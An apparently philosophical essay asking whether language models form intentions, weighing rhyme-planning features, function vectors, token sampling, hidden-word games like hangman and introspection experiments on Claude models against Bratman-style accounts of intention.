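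The two groups also use different standards. Maar and colleagues count a model as planning backward if its lines favour the intended rhyme more than chance, while Hanna and Ameisen look for lines that clearly make the rhyme easier to reach. A Qwen model whose lines only slightly favour the intended rhyme would meet only the first standard. Both groups report that planning gets stronger in larger models, so their findings are closer than their headline claims.

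The studies agree more when the plan covers only a word or two. Hanna and Ameisen gave models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because "accountant" comes after it. The two smallest Qwen-3 models always wrote "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80 per cent of the "an" cases right. Removing the features for the coming noun made "an" less likely, and amplifying them helped models that had failed. In Maar and colleagues' question-answering experiment, steering towards a different noun at the question mark also shifted the choice between "a" and "an" in all 23 models.

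Hanna and Ameisen answer the objection that "an accountant" works like a single long word and so needs no planning. They use sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model has to write "is" because the coming number is 1, and "is 1" is hard to treat as one word.

In a small minority of couplets, the larger Qwen-3 models also had features for a particular word shortly before writing it, such as "night" before "in the night". Adding such features while a model continued children's stories sometimes made it write a whole phrase that suited the word, such as "had a recurring dream", though the effect was sensitive to the strength of the steering. These results suggest that a model can plan a short phrase without planning a whole line.

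### A plan or a forecast?

In at least some poems, Haiku represented a particular word before it began the line, and changing that representation changed both the last word and the words leading up to it. This passes one test for an intention, since the text changed as we would expect from what was represented. In open models, the evidence for planning over a whole line is mostly about a rhyme sound, not a particular word, and in most of them the information about that sound stays at the word the user supplied.

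Even in Haiku, the state could be a forecast rather than an intention. Language models learn from lines by human poets, many of whom presumably chose a rhyme first and wrote towards it. Guessing the ending of such a line early helps to predict the words before it. We should therefore expect backward planning even from a system that only predicts text, if it predicts well. It would represent "rabbit" at the line break and make "like" more probable as a result.

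None of these experiments forced unexpected words into the middle of a line to see whether the model would return to the planned ending. Hanna and Ameisen came closest when they steered a model towards one rhyme while giving it a line written for another. The model reached the new rhyme as often as it did from a line written under steering, but it only had to supply the last word, so it couldn't adjust the words leading up to the rhyme.

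The poems that ended in "green" give another reason to doubt that a planned word is like an intention. Someone who intends to rhyme with "light" has a reason to reject "green", because her intentions for the line have to be consistent. Haiku usually ended the line with the injected word anyway. The injection may have been too strong for the model to counteract, and in an ordinary run the rhyme does help to select the word. But these experiments give no sign that the model checks a planned word against the rhyme once that word is active. It is also unclear whether the model settles on one word in an ordinary run, since "habit" and "rabbit" were both active at the line break.

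## Does a planned word settle anything, or only make an outcome more likely?

The features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break, which Iwan Williams takes as a sign that Claude 3.5 Haiku had not committed to either word. He makes this point in his paper "Intention-like representations in language models?", which was still under review when he discussed it on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast in early 2026. The paper compares two kinds of state with the five marks of an intention. The first kind, which Lindsey and colleagues call output features, promotes a particular output, such as "rabbit". The second kind, the function vector, represents a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. The paper's abstract on PhilPeople describes the result as mixed.

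### Function vectors

Someone who reads "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up" will probably continue with "down" without being asked for opposites. Language models can also pick up a task from examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for a state inside the model that represents the task.

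Researchers averaged the activations of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, at the last token of many prompts that contained examples of opposites. They then gave the model a new word with no examples and added this average to its activations at layer 12. The model produced the word's opposite 24.3 per cent of the time.

To find a more effective state, they looked for the attention heads that carry the task. They scrambled the examples so that each word had a random partner, which hides the task. Then they replaced one head's output with its average output on intact examples, and measured how much this helped:

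effect of a head = P(right answer | scrambled examples, output replaced) − P(right answer | scrambled examples)

They averaged this effect over many tasks and prompts, and kept the ten heads with the largest effects out of GPT-J's 448. The function vector for a task is the sum of those heads' average outputs on that task:

*v*(task) = *ā*₁(task) + *ā*₂(task) + … + *ā*₁₀(task)

Todd and colleagues added the vector at the last token of the prompt, about a third of the way up the layers. These are the average accuracies on six tasks, which included giving opposites, naming capitals and translating English words into French:

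| Model | No examples | No examples, plus vector | Scrambled examples | Scrambled examples, plus vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The figures cover only questions that the model answered correctly when given ten good examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector can restore.

The vector had much less effect when the researchers added it in late layers, so it seems to start a computation that needs the remaining layers. It is also more than a list of likely answers. The vector for opposites translates into tokens such as "lesser", "counterpart" and "wrong". A second vector that the researchers built to match its top 100 words produced the right opposite only 4.8 per cent of the time, compared with 48.2 per cent for the original.

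The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. When prompted with "When I think of the word 'X', it usually means", GPT-J gave the opposite of X 0.3 per cent of the time without the vector and 67.7 per cent of the time with it. Even when the prompt called for a synonym, the vector raised the share of opposites from 2.4 to 52.7 per cent.

### How the two candidates compare with human intentions

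Friedman and Duede describe a common way to decide whether a state is a belief, a desire or an intention, which is to list the typical features of each attitude and check whether the state meets exactly one list. By that method, a state that has most of an intention's features but lacks one isn't an intention. Williams also reports partial matches.

He thinks both candidates do fairly well on distance in time and on abstraction, though he leaves open how far either range extends. The evidence for distance is better for output features, because "rabbit" was active about seven tokens before the model wrote it. A function vector usually affects the next word. In one of Todd and colleagues' examples, the French vector led GPT-J to translate a word and then carry on in French, but they added the vector again at every new token, so the example doesn't show that the resulting state lasts by itself.

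The function vector looks more abstract, because one vector covers the opposites of many different words. How abstract it is depends on how much the prompt can change before the vector stops working. Todd and colleagues tried 20 other prompt layouts, and the vectors still raised GPT-J's average accuracy on prompts without examples from 6.2 to 40.0 per cent. Opielka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested a bigger change in *Causality ≠ Invariance*. They extracted function vectors for the same concept from open-ended and multiple-choice questions, and the two vectors were nearly orthogonal, meaning that they pointed in almost unrelated directions.

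So the vector for opposites may be closer to a readiness to answer in one particular format, and is probably not a general intention to give opposites however the question is asked. *Causality ≠ Invariance* also reports that the parts of the model that encode a concept abstractly differ from the parts that drive its performance on the task. That makes function vectors look less abstract, but it fits the idea that their role is to produce behaviour.

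For planning, Williams finds the better evidence in the couplet, where the features for a rhyme activated features for words that would complete it. He compares this to choosing a means to an end. Research on function vectors wasn't designed to look for such relations, although Todd and colleagues did find that some of the vectors can combine. They asked for the capital of the last country in a list such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", and built a vector for the task from three simpler ones:

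*v*(capital of last) = *v*(copy last) + *v*(capital of first) − *v*(copy first)

With this vector and no examples, GPT-J answered correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent when it had ten examples and no vector. The same method was only 7 per cent accurate when the task was to give the opposite of the last word. Because the researchers combined the task states themselves, the result shows that some task states can be combined successfully, but not that the model plans this way.

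### Can a system trained to predict have directive states?

Both candidates affect what the model writes, so both are directive in the thin sense. It is harder to say whether directing the text is their proper function.

On one view, whether a state settles an outcome or only makes it more likely depends on how the state arose in training. The versions of GPT-J and Llama 2 that Todd and colleagues used had learned only to predict existing text, so the vector for opposites could direct their writing only as a by-product. Haiku was also trained as a chatbot, so its "rabbit" features might have acquired the function of directing its writing, but only if this later training selected them for how they shape the line. Researchers could start to investigate this by comparing a model before and after chatbot training. If the features work identically in both versions, the later training probably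 didn't create them, though it might still have helped to preserve them.

Williams proposes another source of function in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), a talk abstract from the programme of ESPP (2026), a philosophy and psychology conference. (Etiological functions come from a thing's history.) He argues that an AI system has the function of doing whatever people design, deploy or use it to do, even if it learned something else in training. A part then gets its function from what it contributes to that. If people use a chatbot to write rhymes, and the "rabbit" features help by steering the line towards a rhyme, then one function of those features is to steer the line.

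Williams attributes to Hurshman the objection that engineers can't give functions to parts of a network when they don't know what those parts do. He replies with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form tiny plates that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing about the plates, but he thinks forming them was still the minerals' function, since it made the concrete do what its builders wanted.

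The reply seems right for concrete. But Williams developed the account to explain what a network's states represent, and it helps less with intention. On this account, the features direct the line because a user wants a poem. If someone used the same network only to measure how predictable existing poems are, the features would lose that function, although nothing inside the network had changed. A thermostat's setting also gets its directive function from its users, and we don't think that the thermostat intends to warm the room. The account does show that a state can be directive even if the network was trained on prediction.

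Williams complicates this further by suggesting that a state might describe the text while the model reads a prompt and later direct what the model writes. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) describes two similar stages in its account of task vectors, a close relative of function vectors. On that hypothesis, the model first works out what task the examples demonstrate and then applies it to the new question. The same state could mean "these are opposites" in the first stage and "give the opposite" in the second.

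I think a state can be an intention even if it is idle for a while. Someone listening to a long question may already intend to say no, even though they won't speak until the question ends. The two candidates are also active at the point where the model stops reading and starts writing. Todd and colleagues extracted function vectors from attention heads at the last token of the prompt, and the next token was the answer.

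It matters whether the model treats its own lines differently from a user's. Chat systems mark whose turn it is, so researchers could compare the carrot line in the model's own turn with the whole couplet in a user's message. If the "rabbit" features had the same effects on the model's predictions in both places, they would look like a forecast of how such a line ends. If they affected the following words only when the model was writing, that would be better evidence for a directive state.

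### The argument from rival words

Commitment is where Williams thinks both candidates fall furthest short of human intentions. His argument about the couplet, in its strictest form, runs like this:

1. An intention settles on one option and rules out its rivals.
2. At the line break, "rabbit" and "habit" are both active, and both influence the words that follow.
3. If both influence the line, the model has not ruled out either.
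4. Therefore, neither state is an intention.

Williams does not take the last step, and says only that the states differ from intentions in this respect. "Artificial Artists and their Intentions", which he wrote with Nina Rajcic and others, takes a more favourable view. Its abstract on PhilPeople distinguishes three kinds of intention that philosophers have thought necessary for making art, and argues that all three may arise in at least some generative models. The two papers are compatible if making art requires less commitment than a plan in Bratman's sense.

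The idea behind the first premise is widely accepted. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) uses Cohen and Levesque's definition of intention as "choice with commitment", and follows Bratman in holding that an intention limits which other intentions an agent can adopt. If "rabbit" were an intention about how to end the line, it should rule out "habit".

But people sometimes have intentions that conflict. Someone might intend to meet a friend for lunch on Friday and also intend to catch a flight that morning, without noticing that both are on the same day. Williams allows for such exceptions, and says that people are under rational pressure to avoid them. The premise is therefore more plausible as a claim about the whole system, which should tend to drop one of two conflicting intentions, as the woman would cancel one of her plans when she looked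 at her calendar. If a model routinely kept rival endings active and nothing ever pushed it to drop one, it would be more natural to say that it had no intention about the last word than that it had many conflicting ones.

Even so, the model might have a more general intention. Bratman can decide to get to the airport and still be comparing the cab and the bus. Similarly, a model might intend to end the line with a rhyme for "grab it" while "rabbit" and "habit" are still competing. The argument from rival words doesn't rule this out, so the rhyme is a better candidate for an intention than either word, though the poems that ended in "green" still count against it.

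The second premise claims that the features for both words were active and that both shaped the line Haiku wrote, but the evidence for the latter claim is thin. The phrase "like a starving rabbit" suits a rabbit and not a habit. Haiku used "habit" when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit", but "habit" may have been only a backup that had no effect while "rabbit" was available. Researchers could test this by suppressing "habit" alone. The probabilities of words such as "like" should change if "habit" was influencing the line, and stay about the same if it was only a backup.

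Williams also points out that the model assigns probabilities to several possible last words, so it might write "rabbit" in most runs and "habit" in a few. This is weaker evidence than the overlap at the line break, because the model might settle on one word even though token sampling later sometimes produces another.

### Could the model settle on a word later?

The third premise assumes that if the model settles on an ending at all, it does so by the line break. But the model may still represent several endings at that point and settle on one later, just as people consider several options before they decide. A diner reading a menu may want both the cake and the fruit, and may still want the cake after she orders the fruit. Someone who examined her brain while she was reading would find signs of both desires, but couldn't conclude that she never decides.

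If so, the model could settle on "rabbit" a few words into the line. "His hunger was" could lead to "rabbit" or "habit", while "His hunger was like a starving" makes "habit" unlikely. But the written words alone may explain this. Once "starving" is on the page, "habit" is a bad continuation for any system that predicts text, whether or not it has internally settled on "rabbit".

If the model settled on an ending late, that would also undermine the evidence for planning. If "habit" was still a likely ending when the model wrote "like", the model chose the means before it had settled on the end. Williams says that planning requires some degree of commitment, so it is hard to separate his favourable verdict on planning from his doubts about commitment. Without a settled ending, "like" may just have become more probable because it suits one likely ending.

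Perhaps settling comes in degrees, so that a model could be mostly settled on "rabbit". But the degree can't simply be the probability of the word. Suppose "rabbit" and "habit" are the only possible endings and have equal scores, so each has a probability of one half. If something raises the score for "rabbit" by 2, the probabilities become

P("rabbit") = *e*² / (*e*² + 1) ≈ 0.88

P("habit") = 1 / (*e*² + 1) ≈ 0.12

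"Habit" is now much less likely, but only because the probabilities have to add up to one. Its own score hasn't changed, and if something later raises that score by 2 as well, the two words will be level again. A state that settled the choice would weaken the support for "habit" itself, or stop later considerations from restoring it. A model could do this partially, so in a sense settling comes in degrees, depending on how much influence the rival word loses.

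Williams accepts that researchers may yet find a state that chooses among the candidates. But he suspects the problem goes deeper, because language models always have many features active at once, and biasing the output may be good enough for their tasks. Brains also do many things at once, so parallel activity alone doesn't rule out settling. His point about tasks is stronger, because a model learning to predict other people's poems does best if it keeps giving "habit" some probability for as long as the poet might use it. Settling early on "rabbit" would make its predictions worse every time the poet chose "habit". This might not hold for a model that learns from its own writing, since a line that wavers between two endings is likely to be bad.

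### How to test whether rivals drop out

An experiment on this would have to track the rival word's features as well as how often the last word changes. Researchers could choose first lines after which the features for two endings, such as "rabbit" and "habit", are active, and keep the next few words fixed to a phrase that suits both, such as "His hunger was". They could then strengthen the "rabbit" features slightly at the line break, staying within the range that occurs in ordinary runs, and track the "habit" features at later positions. If the "habit" features weakened, or suppressing them no longer affected the line, "rabbit" would be excluding its rival. If they kept their usual strength and effect, the two words would just be adding their separate influences.

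The experiment should also include control words that aren't rivals. An intention to end on "rabbit" is no reason to avoid "hunger" earlier in the line, so strengthening "rabbit" should leave the features for "hunger" alone. If it weakened the features for almost every word, the cause would probably be a general effect of interfering with the network.

A further test would be to strengthen "habit" by increasing amounts a few words later. If the model only leaned towards "rabbit", the words before the rhyme should shift gradually towards ones that lead to "habit". If it had settled on "rabbit", small increases should have almost no effect, and a large enough one should switch the rest of the line to fit "habit". A sharp switch in the last word alone wouldn't show that the model had settled, because any system that always picks the most likely token will switch as soon as "habit" becomes more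 likely than "rabbit".

The same approach would work for function vectors. Researchers could add the vector for naming a country's capital and the vector for naming its currency while a model writes a few sentences about Japan. If both vectors kept their influence, the text might drift between Tokyo and the yen. If the model had settled on one task, the features for the other should fade, and the text should stay with the chosen task even after the researchers stopped adding both vectors. The test would be worth running on models before and after training on their own writing, to see whether that training makes them better at excluding competing tasks.

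## Is the choice made when a word is sampled and written down?

"Rabbit" and "habit" may both still be possible when Claude 3.5 Haiku starts its line about the carrot, but only one of them ends up in the poem. If settling on a word means ruling out the alternatives, the obvious place to look for the choice is the step where the sampling procedure picks a token and the system writes it into the text.

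### How the system draws a word

A formula called the softmax turns the network's scores for the tokens into probabilities. If *s*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, and *T* is a setting called the temperature, then

P(token *i*) = exp(*s*ᵢ / *T*) / [exp(*s*₁ / *T*) + exp(*s*₂ / *T*) + …]

Here exp(*x*) is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*, and the sum in the brackets covers the whole vocabulary. Suppose that only three words are possible, with scores of 2 for "rabbit", 1 for "habit" and 0 for a third word. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. "Rabbit" therefore has a probability of 7.39 / 11.11, or about 67 per cent. A temperature of 0.5 doubles every score before the exponential, which widens the gaps, and a temperature of 2 narrows them:

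| Word | Score | *T* = 2 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "rabbit" | 2 | 51% | 67% | 87% |
| "habit" | 1 | 31% | 24% | 12% |
| third word | 0 | 19% | 9% | 2% |

A program then generates a random number between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 1, it might write "rabbit" if the number is below 0.67, "habit" if it is between 0.67 and 0.91, and the third word otherwise. Many systems discard the least likely tokens before drawing the number. Top-p sampling, for example, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen share. If that share were 90 per cent, it would keep "rabbit" and "habit" and discard the third word.

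As the temperature falls towards zero, the probability of the top token approaches 1. Greedy decoding, which produced the carrot couplet, always takes the token with the highest score, so the choice is not random.

Whoever runs the model can adjust the temperature to give "habit" a 24 per cent chance, a 12 per cent chance or no chance, without changing the scores or the activations just before the word.

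### Does the draw settle anything?

The argument for placing the choice at sampling is that no earlier step rules out the alternatives as completely. The softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so unless a cut-off has removed "habit", the model could still write it until "rabbit" is sampled.

But an option can disappear without anyone deciding against it. If a woman is torn between two flats and someone else rents one, she has only one left, but she hasn't made up her mind. Sampling depends on the probabilities and a random number, so the carrot, the rhyme and the user's request can affect it only through the probabilities. They may explain why "rabbit" was likely, but only the random number explains why the system wrote "rabbit" this time and not "habit".

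Whether the draw happens outside the network matters less than whether it responds to reasons. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) treats the network, the sampling procedure and the user interface as one system, and we could say that any agent here is that whole system. The sampling procedure would then be part of the agent, but no more responsive to reasons than before.

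With greedy choice, the system always writes the word the network scores as most probable, so the network's computation explains why it wrote "rabbit" and not "habit". The final step only reads out the result of that computation, so the decision, if there was one, was made earlier.

### Picking, choosing and drawing lots

In a 1977 paper, the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished choosing from picking. As the legal scholar Cass Sunstein explains in *Picking vs. Choosing*, we choose when our preferences determine which option we take, and we pick when we are indifferent between the options and just take one. For example, a shopper who wants a can of soup from a shelf of identical cans can only pick.

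People often pick one option without a reason to prefer it, as when a shopper takes one can rather than the next, and they still act intentionally. *The Concept of Picking* argues that when reasons leave several options open, the agent falls back on a causal process that has nothing to do with reasons. So the use of a random number doesn't by itself prevent sampling from being a choice.

Sampling a word is more like holding a lottery in which some words have more tickets than others. Even if we treat the scores as preferences, which is generous, the draw isn't choosing, because the differences in score don't determine the result. At a temperature of 1, the system writes something other than the top word one time in three. The draw isn't picking either, because "rabbit" and "habit" have different scores, whereas the shopper's cans are equally good. *The Concept of Picking* also distinguishes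 picking from selection by a formal lottery, such as a coin toss.

When two friends toss a coin to choose a restaurant, the toss settles where they eat because they have decided to follow the result. A language model makes no such decision about its own sampling, because a developer or user sets the temperature.

Even greedy choice may not reveal a preference. If two tokens had the same score, the program would need a fixed rule, such as taking the one that comes first in the vocabulary. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Ullmann-Margalit's collected papers makes the same point about someone who always takes the left-hand can of soup. She may take it because that is how she always breaks ties, without preferring it.

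Sampling looks most like picking when several words would do equally well. Suppose a model is about to tell a user to drive to the car wash, and "should" and "ought to" are equally likely. The draw settles only the wording, so any intention to give that advice formed before the draw. Similarly, once Bratman has settled on taking a cab to the airport, he can take whichever one comes first.

A request for a random number is an especially clear case because no number is better than another. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) includes a reasoning text in which a model writes down 45, 56, 73 and 7 and expresses doubt that any of them is truly random. It then returns to 43, which it had mentioned earlier, and writes that it will "settle on 43". The model had sampled and written the other numbers too, and had remarked that one of them might be the answer, so sampling and writing a number was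 not enough to make it the model's choice.

### Is the whole state before the word an intention?

If sampling a word comes too late to be the decision, the intention may be the model's whole state just before sampling, as Vera (2026) proposes in *Intention Collapse*. This state includes the activations, stored information from earlier positions, any retrieved documents, and control settings. Vera calls its reduction to a single sequence of words "intention collapse". Many different states could lead to the same words, so a reader can't recover the state from the text.

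This definition is too broad for the causal theory of action, which needs to separate an intention from the beliefs and desires that cause it. Vera's state contains whatever the model has in place of intentions, beliefs and desires. It also contains the features for both "habit" and "rabbit", so it can't be what rules out "habit". "Collapse" is also a misleading word for what happens to the state, because only the output narrows to one token. The stored activations remain, and the network adds to them at the next position.

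Vera measures how decided an intention is by its entropy, the uncertainty in the probabilities for the next token:

*H* = −[P₁ log₂ P₁ + P₂ log₂ P₂ + …]

The three words in the example give an entropy of about 1.2 bits at a temperature of 1, and the entropy would be zero if one token were certain to appear. Vera takes lower entropy to mean a more decided intention. But the content of a model's answer could be settled while the probability is split evenly between two synonyms, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. The entropy could also be close to zero because the answer is almost certain to begin with "The", even if nothing else has been worked out.

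In a small experiment, Vera gave 200 school maths problems to a compressed version of Mistral-7B, an open model. When the model reasoned in writing, its accuracy rose from 5.5 to 53 per cent, and the entropy of its next-token prediction fell from 1.42 to 0.37 bits. But the entropy predicted little about individual problems. A probe on the model's internal state reached an AUROC of 0.65 with written reasoning and 0.56 without it, where 0.5 is chance. The lower entropy may not reflect a firmer intention. Worked solutions tend to open in a few standard ways, and final answers tend to repeat the last line of the working, so the next token is easy to predict at either point.

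Vera also distinguishes micro-collapse, which happens at each token, from macro-collapse, in which a plan formed before the first token shapes a whole stretch of text. Macro-collapse would be much closer to an intention. The experiments on early answers and rhymes set out to test whether such plans exist, which can't be determined from entropy at a single token.

### When one word changes the outcome

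Each sampled token becomes input for everything that follows. The model can write a correction later, but the original token stays in the text. Sampling an unlikely token can therefore take a reply in a direction that the model's earlier states hardly favoured.

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for single tokens that have this effect, which they call forking tokens. They asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, a question and recorded its greedy reply. At each position in the reply, they tried the other tokens that the model might plausibly have written, sampled many continuations from each, and noted the final answers. This gives the probability of an answer at any point, averaged over the possible next words *w*:

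P(answer) = sum over *w* of P(*w*) × P(answer, given *w*)

For example, suppose the next token is a comma 60 per cent of the time and "who" 40 per cent of the time. The model then answers A in 90 per cent of runs after a comma, but in only 10 per cent after "who". Before the token is sampled, the probability of A is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 58 per cent. Afterwards it is either 90 or 10 per cent.

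Bigelow and colleagues used a statistical test to find sudden shifts of this kind, and found many across seven tasks. In one reply, the most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct, until the 34th token, when the probabilities swung abruptly to Mia Sara, which was wrong. The reply was greedy, meaning that the system took the most likely next token at every step. This doesn't guarantee the most likely final answer, so the system could still arrive at one that had been less likely than the correct one.

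Some forks are easy to understand. If a model working out who the British head of state is writes that the year is 2021 rather than 2024, it will probably name Queen Elizabeth instead of King Charles. Bigelow and colleagues found more surprising forks at punctuation marks and spaces, and at a choice between "that" and "who". They suggest that such forks might mean that models don't plan their final answers, and in effect decide on the outcome as the system samples each token.

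Sampling a comma can change the answer without being a decision about it, because an intention to give answer A has to concern answer A, and a comma doesn't. Similarly, a driver who sneezes and misses her turning may end up in a different town without having decided to go there. Bigelow and colleagues offer another explanation that fits this better. A model might be considering two versions of a story, one of which tends to start with "Billy woke" and the other with "Billy awoke". Sampling the word would then select between two outcomes the network already represented.

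Forks also occur without random sampling. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes three school maths problems on which Llama-3.2-3B, using greedy choice, went wrong at a single common token. In one solution, the model wrote a comma after "There are 4 friends" and left out the child whose birthday it was. When the researchers weakened a direction in the activations that favours common tokens, the model wrote "invited" instead of the comma, included the child and got the right answer. "Invited" had already been among the model's top three candidates. The paper offers these cases only as illustrations, but they suggest that a fork depends on how close the candidates are, whether or not the system draws at random.

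### Twenty questions

In twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. Shanahan and colleagues argue that a chatbot playing the first role doesn't choose an object at the start, as a person would. It gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, and when the other player gives up, it names an object that fits them all.

Many chat programs let the user regenerate the last reply. If the user regenerates the reply that reveals the chatbot's object, the chatbot will sometimes name a different one that fits its earlier answers just as well. Shanahan and colleagues offer this as evidence because they think it couldn't happen if the chatbot had really thought of an object. Both replies start from the same text and therefore the same activations, as in Jo's repeated runs about the car wash. But a model that named an elephant in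 98 runs out of 100 would also "sometimes" name something else, so it matters how often the object changes.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, developed a way to measure this. They told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without revealing it. In separate conversations, they then asked whether the number was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, with 200 trials for each number. If a model always has exactly one number in mind and answers honestly, it should say yes to each number exactly as often as it thinks of that number. The rates must therefore add up to one:

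P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1

For 11 of the 17 models, the total was below 0.05. These models almost always answered no, whichever number the researchers asked about. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models were estimating how likely a guess was to be right, and any single guess is probably wrong.

A total close to 1 isn't enough to show that a model has a number in mind. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.09 when choosing from ten numbers, but 2.18 with three numbers and 0.08 with twenty. Its answers for ten numbers also depended on the temperature. At 1, it answered yes to 7 in 61 per cent of trials and to 6 in 20 per cent. At 0.1, it answered yes to 7 in 90 per cent and hardly ever to anything but 6 or 7. This is close to what we would see if the model always thought of 7. Huang and colleagues attribute it to a bias towards 7, which people also have,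 and the test can't distinguish a model that has settled on 7 from one that tends to say yes when someone mentions 7.

They also played a long version of twenty questions with GPT-4o, using up to 250 questions that compared a hidden object with others in size, weight and similar properties. The model avoided contradicting itself in only 13.5 per cent of games. This rose to only 21 per cent when the researchers told it the object at every step, and to 27.5 per cent when they also gave it the correct rankings of the objects. Many contradictions therefore came from something other than the lack of a fixed object.

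Consistent answers don't prove there is a fixed object either. *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025) scores models on a similar game, which a model loses as soon as its answers rule out every possible word. A model could win without ever settling on a word if, after each question, it picked an answer that left at least one word possible.

### Secrets that have to be written down

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) combined the two ideas by splitting a single game into several continuations. A model hosted a game of hangman, so it had to think of a word while the other player guessed letters. After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation and, in one copy, asked the model to reveal its word. In the other copies, they asked about five words that fitted the letters so far, checking separately whether each was the model's word. To pass, the model had to say yes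 to the word it revealed and no to the rest. In a second task, the model played a patient with a hidden illness.

Models that saw only the conversation usually failed. They did much better when the system gave them a private note, which they updated on every turn and the player couldn't see. These are the pass rates, with 50 games for each figure:

| Model | Hangman, conversation only | Hangman, private note | Illness, conversation only | Illness, private note |
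|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 76% | 2% | 70% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 98% | 26% | 96% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4% | 92% | 12% | 18% |
| Qwen3-235B | 12% | 100% | 14% | 56% |

All four are reasoning models, so they may well have written down a word in their reasoning on the first turn. But chat systems usually discard the reasoning between turns, and the researchers did the same in the conversation-only condition. When the researchers kept the reasoning, the models passed 82 to 98 per cent of the hangman games. Shanahan and colleagues had predicted that recording the object in a hidden monologue would solve the problem.

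Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that a system can't play properly if it has access only to the public conversation. Suppose the player has uncovered "ca_", so the word could be "cat" or "car", and then guesses "t". The host should say yes if the word is "cat" and no if it is "car". But the conversation is identical in both cases, so the system has the same probability of saying yes in each and can't be right in both.

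The proof assumes that either word could lie behind the same conversation. A model that always thought of "cat" after exactly those words would escape it, since its activations could carry "cat" from turn to turn and it would answer correctly every time. What the proof rules out is a secret that differs between runs while the text stays the same. Since the text and the weights determine every activation, a model can settle on "cat" in one run and "car" in another only if some difference in the text records which it was. (The difference needn't be obvious. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a model could write the object into the visible conversation in code.)

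When chance decides between two options, the result can affect later text only if the system writes it down. The draw may not itself be a decision, but any later state that depends on its result has to get that result from the text. This is a better argument that the choice is made when the word is written than the fact that sampling rules out the other candidate words.

### Can a written plan be an intention?

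The private note in the hangman experiment was a short text, usually under 100 tokens, with sections for goals and plans, important facts and current inferences. Because the system added it to the prompt on every turn, the note served some of the functions that Bratman assigns to plans. The secret word stayed the same between turns, determined which letters the model should reveal, and gave the model a reason to reject the other words that fitted.

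A plan written in a model's prompt guides the model only if the network's computations respond to it, so the right content alone does not make a note an intention. Qwen3-32B passed only 18 per cent of the illness games when it had its note, and 16 per cent when it kept all its reasoning. The note preserved the secret, but Baldelli and colleagues found that the model had a strong tendency in this task to reveal the illness outright.

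Part of the note's stability in the results above also came from the program around the model, which took it through a fixed series of steps that included updating the note. When Qwen3-32B had to choose when to update the note, its pass rate in hangman fell from 92 to 12 per cent. A model that relies on such a program may still have something like an intention, but the program provides much of the consistency that we would normally expect the intention to provide.

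If there is an intention in such a system, it probably consists of the written plan together with whatever makes the network follow it. This account fits agents that work on a task for hours better than it fits the couplet. A written plan can outlast any single forward pass, and the agent can return to it after finishing a step. An activation can persist too, but if the system drops the earlier text to save space, a written summary may be all that remains.

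Hangman tests whether a model keeps to a plan, but not whether it revises the plan when it has reason to. A stricter test would be to tell the model halfway through the game that its word is against the rules. If the model still intends to play, it should choose a new word that fits the letters already on the board, and then stick to it. Keeping the forbidden word would show that the model persists but doesn't respond to reasons as Bratman expects, while accepting a different word on every turn would show that its plan wasn't stable.

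### Words that the model disowns

If a word became a model's choice just by being written into its reply, it shouldn't matter how the word got there. Lindsey (2025) tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by putting words into the replies of Anthropic's Claude models.

The researcher showed the model a sentence and asked which word came to mind as it read. In place of the model's answer, the researcher filled in a random word, such as "bread", then asked whether the model had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. The models typically called it an accident.

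Lindsey then repeated the experiment but changed the model's activations. To find a direction for "bread", he took the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He added this direction while the model was reading the sentence, before the planted reply. The model now tended to say it had intended "bread", and in one case it made up a reason the word had come to mind. The text of the conversation was the same in both versions, so something else made the difference.

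Adding the direction only at the later question ("Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?") did not have a similar effect. This makes it less likely that the intervention just made the model more agreeable or more inclined to talk about bread. Lindsey also checked that the model could still copy the original sentence, so the added direction had not just overwritten what the model had read.

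Across 50 pairs of sentences and planted words, the effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, and weaker in many of the others. It was clear only in a certain range of layers, and in Opus 4.1 it peaked slightly more than halfway up the model. The comparison between models used the intervention strength and layer that worked best for each, so it shows the intervention's best performance rather than its average. The paper's success rate of about 20 per cent comes from a different test, in which Opus 4.1 had to notice and name a concept that Lindsey had added to its activations.

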